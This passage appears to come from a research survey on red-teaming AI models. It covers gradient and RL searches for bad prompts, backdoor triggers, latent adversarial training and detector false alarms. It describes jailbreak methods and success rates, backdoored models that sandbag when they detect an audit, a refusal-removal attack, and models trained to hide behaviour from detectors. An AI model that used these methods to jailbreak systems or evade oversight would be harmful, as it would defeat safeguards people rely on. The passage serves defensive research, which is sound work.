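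Interactions between tokens cause errors that such checks can't catch. Suppose the score is u × v, where u is 1 if the prompt contains "grey" and v is 1 if it contains "herons". If the prompt contains neither word, adding just one leaves the score at 0, so the estimate for every single substitution is correctly 0. If "grey" is already there, the slope for "herons" is 1 and the search finds it immediately.

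If a detector's score rises with each correct token, a search can find a three-token password within 150,000 ratings. If the score stays flat until all three tokens are right, the search has to guess among about 10^14 combinations, as it would with only a judge. With an existence detector that is also accurate when the search is restricted to a subset of inputs, 48 questions would be enough.

A search can also get stuck on a prompt when replacing any one token makes it worse but replacing several together would make it better. Researchers usually respond by restarting from other prompts.

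### Fluent prompts for a single neuron

Thompson and colleagues used gradient search to study what individual neurons in a language model respond to. Researchers had done this for image models by generating pictures that strongly activate a chosen neuron, a technique called feature visualisation or "dreaming". With text, a search that only raises the activation tends to produce gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for improbable text:

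score = activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

A larger λ produces more natural text and usually a weaker activation. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO) keeps several prompts at once, each with its own λ, so a researcher can choose the balance between the two afterwards.

One neuron in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia responded to phrases such as "for example". The search found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activated it, and that "i.e. for example" did so more strongly than either phrase alone. Finding these by reading ordinary text would have taken a long time.

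The search's results depended heavily on its random starting point. Across 60 starts, the strongest activation it found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below about 5, the neuron also responded to many prompts unrelated to examples, so a run that got no higher could give a wrong impression of what the neuron detects.

In another test, the researchers looked for prompts that made the model continue with a chosen word, such as "dog". They had to exclude prompts containing that word, because otherwise the search often found prompts that just repeated it.

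*ADAPT* (2026) found that stronger fluency penalties made the search worse across the whole set of features it studied. It had tested whether a penalty might also help the search itself, by keeping it away from unproductive gibberish.

### ContextBench

*ContextBench*, which Robert Graham and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the most direct test of whether such searches find the inputs that a red team wants. Joseph Bloom, one of the researchers who posed the problem of eliciting bad contexts, worked on it too. The benchmark has 715 tasks of three kinds:

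- 205 tasks ask for text that strongly activates one internal feature of a model. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, splits the model's activity into these features, each of which ideally represents one concept.
- 500 tasks ask for a change to one sentence in a short story, so that the model predicts a different word at the end.
- 10 tasks use models with a backdoor. The search knows the hidden behaviour and has to find the trigger.

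The researchers compared GCG, EPO and two new versions of EPO. EPO-Assist periodically shows its best prompts to GPT-4o, which suggests more natural variants. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the score and has another language model rewrite most of the rest. Both change several tokens at once, which can get the search out of a dead end. For comparison, the researchers also tested GPT-4o alone, without access to the model's internals.

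The researchers measured fluency by the average surprise per token and accepted only values between 3 and 9. Very low values often mean that a text repeats itself. Five people also rated 80 of the texts, and their ratings agreed closely with this measure (rank correlation 0.94).

The table gives results for 102 features of the model Gemma 2. Activations are scaled so that 1 equals the strongest activation the researchers found in a large collection of ordinary text.

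| Method | Average activation | Features with a fluent result |
|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 101 |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 101 |
| EPO | 3.11 | 101 |
| GCG | 2.11 | 80 |
| Examples from ordinary text | 0.85 | 99 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 75 |

The gradient gave EPO a large advantage. EPO beat GPT-4o on 97% of features, even though GPT-4o had seen a description of each feature and its strongest known examples. Some descriptions were wrong, which misled GPT-4o but not EPO.

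The best search method depends on which score it follows. The results above are for the highest activation on any one token. When the score was the average activation over a whole text, plain GCG scored highest among fluent results, and EPO-Inpainting fell behind both EPO and EPO-Assist.

GPT-4o did best on the stories, producing a larger shift towards the desired word than EPO in 87.5% of cases and than EPO-Assist in 83.3%. But GPT-4o was given the desired word, while the GPT-4o helper in EPO-Assist was not. None of GCG's sentences were fluent enough to count.

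The story searches also made target words more likely in unintended ways. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the search was supposed to make "rash", meaning hasty, the likely description of the plan. EPO produced a sentence about shingles and fever, which made the medical meaning more likely. In a sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each inserted the target word itself in eight, and EPO-Assist did so in two.

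The backdoor tasks come closest to red-teaming. Some models answered science questions correctly unless the prompt contained a password or signs that someone was auditing the model. Another model printed a hateful sentence when given news headlines from 2023. The search's objective was to raise the probability of the hidden behaviour, such as a wrong answer.

| Trigger | EPO | GCG |
|---|---|---|
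| One-token password | 5.1% | 2.5% |
| Two-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Three-token password | 0% | 0% |
| Signs of an audit | 0% | 0% |
| News from 2023 (score out of 10) | 1.1 | 0.0 |

For the passwords, the figures are the share of generated prompts that contained the trigger. They are low even for a single-token password, which a program could find with certainty by trying every token in the vocabulary. Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer passwords to the flat score, which doesn't rise until the complete password appears. Running the search for more steps didn't help.

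A red team could also use other prompts that cause the hidden behaviour. Some of EPO's prompts made the password models give more wrong answers, though fewer than the real triggers did. But at least some of these prompts only confused the model. One added a second question before the real one, and another included an instruction to recite the alphabet. The model then failed to answer the science question, which raised the score without showing that it was withholding the correct answer.

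The researchers then trained a probe on examples with and without the audit trigger, and had EPO optimize prompts for the probe's score instead of the probability of a wrong answer. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real trigger and caused the hidden behaviour almost 100% of the time.

So the same search can fail or succeed depending on its score. But the researchers needed examples of the trigger to train the probe, and a red team looking for its first bad prompt has none. The experiment is more relevant to a team that has a few bad prompts and wants more, or one that has a probe trained without examples of the trigger, like Anthropic's probes for sleeper agents. *ContextBench* didn't test a probe of that kind.

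### Learning from weaker versions of the same model

A team that has found no failures in the final model may have many from earlier in the model's training. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) used these earlier failures to predict where the final model would fail. They tested AI agents in two simulations. In one, the agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it controlled a humanoid body and failed if it fell over.

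The final humanoid agent fell about once in every 110,000 trials, and its whole training had taken only 300,000. Learning to predict its falls from its own trials would have required far more trials than the training did. Earlier versions fell much more often, and the developers already had records of their trials. The researchers trained a network on these records to estimate the chance of failure from the stage of training and the starting conditions (the shape of the track or the position of the body).

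Each search for failures drew many random starting conditions, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted chance of failure, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median results for five agents of each type.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Trials to find a failure by random testing | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Trials with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in trials | 198 times | 3,100 times |
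| Time by random testing | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |

Training the predictor took another 5 minutes for driving and 70 minutes for the humanoid. Including training time, the search was still 27 times faster than random testing for driving and 61 times faster for the humanoid.

A simpler method was to repeat the starting conditions that had caused failures in training. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 trials to find a failure, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others. The predictor could identify new conditions similar to those that had caused the earlier failures.

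The search depends only on how the predictor ranks the starting conditions, so overestimating every failure probability tenfold wouldn't change it. Uesato and colleagues had to assume that the final agent fails in similar ways to its predecessors. That is plausible for an agent that gradually learns to keep its balance. But if a language model starts to conceal bad behaviour only late in training, its earlier versions provide no examples of it.

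The simulator in these experiments also showed without error whether the body had fallen, so a false alarm from the predictor wasted one trial but could not be mistaken for a real failure.

### People searching with a classifier's help

It is harder to judge whether a failure is real when that requires reading text. In 2022, the nonprofit Redwood Research tried to build a story-writing system that would never describe a new injury, as a stand-in for an AI that must never cause a catastrophe. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and a classifier rejected it if the estimated probability of an injury was too high. A failure was a sentence that described a new injury but was accepted by the classifier.

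For *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues paid people to find such failures by trying to lower the classifier's score while keeping the injury in the text. The searchers could see the score change as they typed, so they could tell when they were getting closer, as Ziegler explains in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*.

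The researchers later added two tools. One highlighted the words with the largest gradients, which were likely to affect the score most. The other offered replacements for any word, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The person using them made sure that the sentence still described an injury.

These tools cut the average time to find a failure in the original classifier from 20 minutes to 13. Once the classifier had been trained on earlier failures, they cut the average from 44 minutes to 26. Following the score therefore saved people about 35–40% of their time, far less than the predictor saved in Uesato's simulations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because people working without the suggestions could also see the score.

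The tools may help more with serious failures. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022), Redwood Research describes a sentence that a researcher wrote with the tools after the paper came out, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of containing an injury, low enough to pass. Writing it took about 40 minutes, and the researcher produced much of the text by replacing word after word with the tool's best suggestion.

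Most of the paid searchers' examples were much milder. In one, a character only hints that somebody's throat was cut the day before. Redwood had told the searchers to get the score as low as possible while keeping an injury, so they ended up with borderline cases. This is a general risk of following a score, because the easiest way to improve the score is often to make the failure less clear. The red team then gets examples that are technically valid but matter little.

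Training on these examples made new failures take about twice as long to find, but it didn't measurably reduce failures on ordinary stories. Redwood suspects that the classifier partly learned to recognise the style of the searchers' examples. Redwood also concluded that it should have retrained the classifier more often, so that people couldn't keep using the same tricks.

### Training a generator on the score

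A red team can also use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write the prompts. The generator writes many prompts, each prompt gets a reward, and training adjusts the generator to write more prompts like those with high rewards. This method needs only the tested model's replies and a detector to score them, so it works without the model's gradient.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a 280-billion-parameter chatbot this way in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. The generator wrote questions, the chatbot answered, and a smaller classifier estimated the probability that each answer was offensive. Without any training, the generator produced 500,000 questions, and the classifier labeled 3.7% of the answers offensive. After reinforcement learning, the rate rose to over 40%.

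But 78% of the questions from this generator contained the word "invisible", because it kept producing one kind of question that worked. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original generator's style made the questions more varied but lowered the success rate. With the strongest penalty, the questions were about as varied and effective as those that paid people had written for an earlier dataset.

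Perez and colleagues used the same classifier to provide the reward and to measure success. The 40% therefore includes any harmless answers that the generator learned to elicit because the classifier mislabeled them as offensive. They warn that a flawed classifier may produce many false positives, in which case they recommend having people or other classifiers check its findings.

In *No Offense Taken* (2023), a smaller replication, reinforcement learning helped much more when the question generator was already good at eliciting offensive replies. It raised the rate of offensive replies from 42% to 69% for one generator, but only from 3.7% to 4.2% for another. Training can reinforce only what a generator sometimes does, so a generator that rarely succeeds has little to learn from. The first generator's questions also became more alike during training.

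### Rewarding variety

Finding the same failure repeatedly teaches a red team little more than finding it once. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, says early reinforcement learning produced narrow results because it lacked an incentive to explore. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) added a reward for prompts that differ from earlier ones. The resulting generator covered a wider range of prompts than existing methods and was at least as effective at eliciting bad replies.

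A generator can also learn to raise its novelty score without doing anything useful. That score depends on what the generator has already written. *DiveR-CT* (2024) found that rewarding prompts for differing in meaning from earlier ones encourages variety at first but becomes less effective as training continues.

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), OpenAI first uses a language model to produce a varied list of goals, each with its own criteria for success. The generator then receives one goal at a time and earns a reward only if the reply meets that goal's criteria. A question that achieves one goal usually earns nothing for the others, whereas with a single classifier for all offensive text, the generator could earn the full reward every time by repeating one successful question. In the multi-step part, the generator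 makes several attempts in a row and earns more for attempts that differ from its previous ones.

### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained a generator that receives a description of a behaviour and writes a prompt to elicit it. Their simplest task is to make the model under test produce an exact text y. The reward for a prompt x is log p(y | x), the log probability that the model replies with y. This reward rises even when y becomes only slightly more likely, a change that a yes-or-no verdict could miss.

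The training has three stages:

1. The researchers run the model on ordinary prompts, collect its replies, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the reply. Going from prompt to reply is easy, so this provides plenty of examples for the harder reverse task.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for each target text. Training then favours those that make the target more likely.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage with a penalty for prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, which pushes it towards new strategies.

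The third stage was necessary because the investigator often learned to ask the model to repeat the target text. Such a prompt scores very well but reveals nothing about the model. Once the penalty lowered the score for this strategy, the investigator tried others, such as writing the beginning of a famous quotation that would naturally continue with the target.

The full objective also rewards variety and natural language. With both terms at a weight of 1, an ideal investigator would produce each prompt with probability proportional to its probability as ordinary text times the probability that it leads to y. A generator guided by exact probability estimates would produce prompts in the same proportions, but the investigator doesn't need estimates for restrictions.

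For behaviours that no exact text can define, such as making up facts, a second language model checks the reply against a written criterion. Li and colleagues report an 85% success rate for eliciting false statements. Their investigators also succeeded on 100% of a set of harmful requests against a model with 8 billion parameters, and on 98% against one with 70 billion. Common failures of this kind are easier to find than a hidden password, though. The investigator first learns from ordinary prompts and replies, so it would have little to build on when searching for a trigger unlike anything in them.

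*AuditBench* (2026) tested an investigator without such training, Claude Haiku 4.5, by giving it tools to find hidden behaviours in other models. Some tools read or changed the models' internal activity. Others had a helper model write many varied prompts and returned the replies. The investigator did best with tools that didn't use the models' internals. It could read a suspicious reply and decide what to ask next, which a search that receives only a score can't do.

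### A reward for failures that never appear

If a model misbehaves once in a billion replies, a generator in training will probably never succeed. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, describes this as a sparse-reward problem and presents a remedy called the propensity bound.

The idea is to write the bad reply first and then measure how likely the model would be to give it. Suppose a second model q writes only bad replies y to a prompt x. For any such q, the following holds:

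log P(bad reply | x) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

Here p is the model under test, and the average is over replies that q writes. Suppose q always writes the same insecure function, so log q is 0. If the coding assistant would write that function with probability 10^-12 after one prompt and 10^-9 after another, its chance of a bad reply to each prompt is at least that high. Sampling would show no failures for either prompt, but the bound is 1,000 times higher for the second. The generator can therefore improve its prompts long before the first failure appears.

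Like a verifier's bound, this bound can be loose. If the assistant tends to write a different insecure function from the one q proposes, the bound may be very low even for a prompt that often causes failures. The bound also can't guide the search if the chance of each bad reply stays at the same tiny value until the prompt contains a complete password.

Transluce trained generators with this reward to write realistic prompts for open-weight models, including Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. According to a description of the project in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the bound covers how often and how strongly the replies show a given behaviour.

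### When the search fools the detector

Every method so far assumes that a higher score means a better chance of a real failure. A search makes this assumption riskier because it looks for extreme scores, which can come from real failures or from detector errors. Suppose ten prompts cause real failures and score above 0.99. If one in a million harmless prompts also scores that high by accident, a billion harmless prompts contain 1,000 of these false alarms. A search that only tries to raise the score does not favor the ten real failures, so about 99% of the prompts it finds would be false alarms.

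Redwood saw this happen when it tried to replace its human searchers with a language model. Because there was no automatic way to tell whether a sentence really contained an injury, Ziegler and colleagues trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for writing sentences on which the classifiers strongly disagreed. At least one classifier had to be wrong about such a sentence. The researchers wanted injuries that a classifier had missed, but often the sentence was harmless and one classifier had wrongly flagged it. The model's sentences also became too similar to one another, and the researchers dropped the method without measuring how often each problem occurred.

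On ordinary text, the four versions of the classifier wrongly rejected between 24.5% and 27.8% of harmless sentences. The researchers chose a very strict threshold because rejecting a harmless sentence did little harm and they wanted to avoid missing injuries. On a test set of 100,033 examples, the final version missed 2 of 2,447 injuries.

A red team that used this classifier to look for injuries would get about 26,000 warnings from the test set, and about nine in ten would be false. The classifier would still cut a judge's reading from about 41 examples per injury found to about 11. But if only one example in a million were an injury, the judge would still read about 245,000 flagged examples to find one. When failures are rare, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 25% can reduce the judge's reading by at most a factor of four. Uesato's predictor did far better because it ranked the cases,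 which let the researchers test only the highest-ranked ones.

As in the search with an existence detector, misses do more harm than false alarms, because the search skips bad prompts with low scores and the judge never sees them. A team that follows a detector tends to find the kinds of failures it already detects. If the classifier doesn't score dropping a baby as an injury, raising its score won't lead to stories about someone dropping a baby. Redwood's searchers could look for such gaps only because they started from text a person knew was violent and pushed its score down.

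### Limiting false alarms

The most reliable remedy is a judge that had no part in the search. Independent readers checked 1,584 examples that Redwood's searchers submitted in the final test and found an injury in 84% of them. The other 16% were false alarms, even though a person had written each one believing it contained an injury.

Judges also make more mistakes on examples found by a search. Two readers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary examples but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones, because the search had led to ambiguous cases. A judge that makes few errors on ordinary replies may therefore be less reliable on replies that an optimiser has selected.

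In his AXRP interview, Ziegler says that if a second model could replace the human judge and reliably tell which sentences contain injuries, the developers should have used it as their classifier in the first place. He doubts that a generator that starts with the same knowledge as the classifier could reliably produce the classifier's failures. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that people label the generator's examples, which adds knowledge that neither model had. Ziegler agrees that such a generator could still be a good way to choose examples for people to check.

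This difficulty is smaller when the judge can be slow. A red team may need a fast detector to score millions of prompts, but the judge has to check only the few hundred with the highest scores. The team can therefore judge those with a larger model, by running the code that an assistant wrote, or by asking an expert.

Fluency limits remove another group of false alarms. A detector trained on ordinary text may give almost any score to gibberish, so excluding gibberish keeps the search closer to inputs the detector scores reliably. The limits don't exclude fluent requests to repeat the target text. They can also exclude real failures, because a backdoor's trigger may be gibberish.

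Using several detectors can help if they make different mistakes. If three detectors each raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless prompts, independently of each other, all three will do so on only one harmless prompt in a million. The search can then follow the lowest of the three scores, so that a prompt ranks highly only if all three detectors give it a high score. But detectors that start from the same language model or learn from the same examples will share many errors, and all three may still raise false alarms together on close to 1% of harmless prompts. Requiring all three to agree also means missing more real failures. Redwood had some success with the opposite rule, asking people to label examples on which its classifiers disagreed. This made labelling more efficient, though Ziegler didn't consider the improvement large enough to include in the paper.

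A team can also search less aggressively. Uesato and colleagues drew a fresh random sample of cases each time and ran the agent on the one the predictor scored highest. They decided against using the highest-scoring case overall because the predictor might be wrong at exactly that point. With sampling, every case they tested could arise in ordinary use, and a single error in the predictor couldn't misdirect the whole search.

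Finally, the team can label the false alarms as harmless, add them to the detector's training data, and search again. Each round removes the errors that the last search exploited, and the next search looks for new ones. Redwood's experience suggests using many small rounds, since its searchers reused simple tactics for as long as the classifier stayed the same.

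## Can a detector make a model safer when no bad input can be found?

A search guided by a detector's score may find no failure that the judge confirms, even though the score still indicates that one exists. Ordinary adversarial training then has no examples to train on, but the developer can still act on the warning by rejecting or changing the model.

A developer could use the detector for rejection by training many versions of the coding assistant and releasing one that passes. Suppose 10% of the versions have no bad prompt, and the detector passes all of those but also 5% of the unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 versions, 100 safe and 45 unsafe ones pass, so a released version has a 31% chance of being unsafe. If only 1% of the versions are safe, the chance rises to 83%. Training a large model many times is also expensive, so most proposals use the detector's warning to change a single model.

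### Describing a bad input without writing it

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary must produce an input on which the model fails. To make this job easier, Paul Christiano proposed letting the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which is a description that a bad input would satisfy. For the assistant that watches for factors of RSA-2048, the pseudo-input could be "a prompt that contains a factor of RSA-2048". An overseer, either a person or an AI system, judges whether the model would fail on inputs that fit the description. If so, training penalises the model.

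*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, in which Evan Hubinger developed the idea, gives Christiano's two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a good model to avoid failing on any of them, and if a model does fail on one, the adversary must be able to find it easily. Allowing more descriptions as pseudo-inputs makes failures easier to find but also harder for a good model to avoid. If the adversary could submit "a prompt on which the assistant inserts a security hole", every assistant would fail by definition, even a safe one. Christiano therefore excluded such descriptions.

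Hubinger instead allowed almost any description but gave less weight to unlikely ones. In the notation used for the judge, the penalty is

P(α(x)) × P(C(M(x)) = 1 | α(x))

Here M is the model, x is an input it receives after release, and α is the pseudo-input the adversary chose. The statement α(x) means that x fits the description α gives, and C(M(x)) = 1 means that the output is bad. The first factor is the probability that an input fits the description, and the second is the probability that M's output is bad if the input fits. The overseer estimates both. Hubinger's overseer is an "amplified" version of M, a more capable system built from M, at first with people's help.

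Consider the assistant that fails only when a prompt mentions three obscure libraries, each of which appears in one prompt in a thousand.

| Pseudo-input | Chance that a prompt fits | Chance of failure if it fits | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | 1 | 10^-9 | 10^-9 |
| Mentions the first library | 10^-3 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 |
| Mentions all three | 10^-9 | 1 | 10^-9 |

The penalty is the same each time because every bad prompt fits all three descriptions, but the overseer's work differs enormously. With "any prompt", it has to recognise a one-in-a-billion failure without help, whereas with all three libraries named, it would find the failure with a single test. Hubinger points out that somebody still has to do the work of finding the failure, and a pseudo-input only divides that work between the adversary and the overseer.

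The overseer must also be able to recognise a safe model. If it is unsure about everything it can't test, it will penalise safe and unsafe models alike. Hubinger considered this the most critical requirement, and thought the approach was unlikely to work without tools that let the overseer understand the model's internals very well.

An overseer built from a deceptive model might also be deceptive. Hubinger suggested using an earlier, trusted version of the model instead. If that version finds a problem, it can run a binary search through the saved versions to find where the problem began, and developers can retrain from just before that point.

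### Changing the model's activations

Latent adversarial training needs neither a bad prompt nor a description of one. The adversary changes the model's activations, the internal numbers that it computes while processing a prompt. Let f be the part of the model that turns a prompt x into activations, and g the part that turns activations into an output. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The adversary looks for a small change δ that makes g(f(x) + δ) as far as possible from the right response y.
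2. Training adjusts the model's weights so that it gives the response y despite the change.

Unlike text, activations can change by tiny amounts, so an adversary that modifies them can follow the gradient directly. Modifying activations might also expose failures whose triggers nobody can write. For example, an assistant that misbehaves when given a factor of RSA-2048 must represent the result of checking for one somewhere in its activations. The adversary can't supply a factor, but it may be able to change the result from "no" to "yes".

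In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) planted eight backdoors in each of several models, then trained the models further without the triggers. They measured how well each training method balanced performance on ordinary data against robustness. On an image classifier, latent adversarial training improved this balance by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both for 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack and for backdoors triggered by a patch. For backdoors triggered by natural features of an image, the advantage was only 1.5%. On a classifier trained with Redwood's injury data, it was about 1% for both attacks and backdoors.

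The results for a 7-billion-parameter language model were mixed. Latent training removed backdoors better with one dataset, and adversarial training on the embeddings did better with another. Some settings of both methods made the backdoors stronger, and so did some training with random changes.

In these experiments, the adversary only pushed the model away from the right response. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) had it push towards a particular harmful response, usually by changing four layers at once. They trained models to refuse harmful requests, either in the ordinary way or with adversarial changes to both embeddings and activations. The table shows how often attacks on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model succeeded.

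| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The adversarial changes lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 63.9% to 61.3%. The true attack success rates may be lower than the table shows. Sheshadri and colleagues read replies and estimated that, in some cases, most of the "successes" were false alarms by the automatic judge.

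They also tested R2D2, a method that uses GCG to find concrete attack prompts during training. On Llama 2, R2D2 needed more than 700 times as many passes through the model as their own method, which did at least as well on all but one measure. For common failures like these, training on activations can therefore use much less compute than searching for bad inputs, without being less effective.

A backdoor is a harder test because the trigger may have nothing to do with the harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models from an earlier competition, each of which gave harmful answers when a prompt contained a secret trigger phrase. They knew roughly what the harmful answers looked like, and trained the models to prefer harmless ones without using the real triggers. In some runs, they added triggers that a competition team had guessed. The table shows harmlessness scores (higher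 is better) for four of the models when the real trigger was present.

| Trigger | Before | Ordinary training | Latent training | Ordinary, with guessed triggers | Latent, with guessed triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | −4.2 | 3.8 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 0.7 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | −4.4 | 3.0 |

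Latent training helped far more than ordinary training in every case, without anyone finding the trigger. But it didn't remove the backdoors completely. After latent training, the models scored about 4 without the trigger, so the trigger still made their answers worse, especially for "ILoveAppleJuice".

Another experiment suggests that latent training weakens unwanted abilities without fully erasing them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, then repeatedly retrained them on two examples. The retraining restored 75% of the lost performance in models trained with ordinary methods and 60% in models given latent training. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on the choice of layers and the size of the changes.

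*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) reports a possible drawback of latent adversarial training. An attacker with access to a model's internals can often stop it from refusing requests by removing one direction from its activations. After this attack, the original Llama 2 still refused 20% of 520 requests, a version with latent adversarial training refused 17%, and a version trained on changes to its embeddings refused 38%. The difference between the first two is within the margin of error. But the direction taken from the latent-trained model was the most effective against all three versions, apparently because latent training had concentrated refusal in fewer directions. The drawback matters mainly for open-weight models, whose internals anyone can change.

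By 2026, latent training had become a standard baseline for new defences. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used a version in which the adversary takes 16 gradient steps to find each change, and the model trains for 500 steps. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) trains parts of the model against each other. It trains the early layers to get a malicious request through, and the middle layers to hide that request from the later layers, which write the reply. This aims to change how the model represents instructions, so that developers needn't anticipate every harmful way of acting on them.

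### Training until a proof succeeds

Certified training uses a verifier's bound as the training signal. Suppose a network must never output more than 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1, and it computes f(x) = w × ReLU(x) + v × ReLU(−x), with w and v both equal to 1. The network is already safe, because its output never exceeds 1, but interval bounds show only that the output is at most w + v = 2. Training can lower both weights to 0.75, which reduces the bound to 1.5 and proves the network safe without anyone having found a bad input.

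If the network was supposed to compute the absolute value of x, the change that made the proof possible has also made the network's output wrong by 25%. Certified training tends to reduce accuracy in this way because it penalises failures that the verifier can't rule out, including ones that can't happen. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* addresses this by training on a value between the worst loss that an ordinary attack finds and the worst loss that the bound allows.

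A valid bound can't fall below the real worst case, so lowering it through training also limits the real failures. Training can lower an estimated failure probability without making real failures any less likely. But certified training needs useful bounds for every set of inputs that matters, and no verifier can provide those for all the prompts a language model might receive.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

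Some of the researchers who constructed undetectable backdoors in 2022 later looked for ways to remove them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their approach to handwashing, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

They start from a trick for correcting a faulty program without knowing which inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 37 and 45, we pick a random number, say 20, and have the program compute 37 + 20, then 45 − 20, then the sum of those two answers. All three answers are right about 61% of the time, which gives 57 + 25 = 82. If we repeat the process with other random numbers, the most common result is therefore almost certainly right.

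Goldwasser and colleagues applied this idea to models that predict a number. Suppose the true answer is close to a linear function of the input, and an attacker may have corrupted the prediction for one input. The defender runs the model on two random inputs that lie on a straight line with the suspicious one, but not on the suspicious input itself. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 10 and 9 at a distance of 20, the line through these points gives 5 for the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median. A backdoor that affects few inputs will rarely affect the random ones.

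Randomised smoothing also combines many predictions, but they are for inputs close to the suspicious one. An attacker can corrupt the model's predictions throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy.

A third method cleans an entire model whose inputs and outputs are all yes-or-no values. It assumes that the correct answers depend mainly on a limited number of patterns, each strong enough for any accurate model to reflect. The defender uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength again on clean data. A backdoor can't influence the result, because every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of patterns.

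These guarantees require the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest number of random examples. They also require the data to have a suitable structure, such as nearly linear answers and inputs spread uniformly over a known region, which the defender usually has to assume. If the correct answers followed no pattern, the defender could learn nothing about the suspicious input from the model's predictions for other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that the defender might then as well train a new model.

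More complicated patterns make the method much less precise. With linear functions, errors grow roughly in proportion to n, the number of input values. With polynomials of degree d, they can grow by a factor of about (nd²)^d, which is 729 million for 100 values and degree 3. No known pattern of this kind describes what a coding assistant should write, so the results are a proof of principle for language models. The method also guarantees only that a backdoor makes almost no difference to the cleaned model. If honest training would have produced a model with a bad input, the cleaned model may have that bad input too.

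### Failures that no prompt can cause

Latent training may protect a model against activations that no prompt produces, which can waste effort or make the model less useful. Casper and colleagues accept that there are many internal states a network's layers can't produce, and argue that this is what lets the method cover failures nobody has foreseen. But Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem implies that a standard transformer's layers can produce every internal state if an attacker can choose the embeddings freely. Typed text produces only certain embeddings, though, so there is still no prompt that produces most internal states.

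The adversary's changes to the activations must be limited, because an adversary that could change the final layer freely could force the model to output any word, and no amount of training would prevent this. But if the limit is too strict, the adversary may never reach the state that the real trigger produces. Developers can't easily tell where to set the limit, because the size of a change to the activations has no clear meaning in terms of text.

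### Teaching the model to satisfy the detector

Training a model to lower a detector's warning may remove the dangerous behaviour or merely hide it from the detector. The risk of hiding it is greater than when the detector is used only to accept or reject finished models, because training adjusts millions of weights to reduce the warning. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi worries that an estimate of failure probability would have to be extremely reliable to withstand such training.

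One response is to train with the detector before the model learns to deceive. The detector may be good enough to prevent that learning, even if it couldn't detect deception by a model that had already learned it. Developers can also keep a second detector out of training and use it only for testing. If the first detector stops giving warnings but the second doesn't, the training has probably taught the model to avoid triggering the first. If both stop, that is more reassuring, but the two detectors may miss the same things.

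### Failures that are hard to describe

Matolcsi otherwise thinks that training against estimated probabilities is promising and that experiments with much simpler estimators could be useful. In this scheme, the attacker submits a distribution of inputs on which the estimated failure rate is high, and training lowers the estimate. But Matolcsi expects such distributions to be very hard to write. Every sample has to be realistic, and the attacker has to predict that the model may fail on some samples without being able to identify one. If the model waits for convincing evidence of its release, writing such a distribution may be nearly as hard as writing the evidence.

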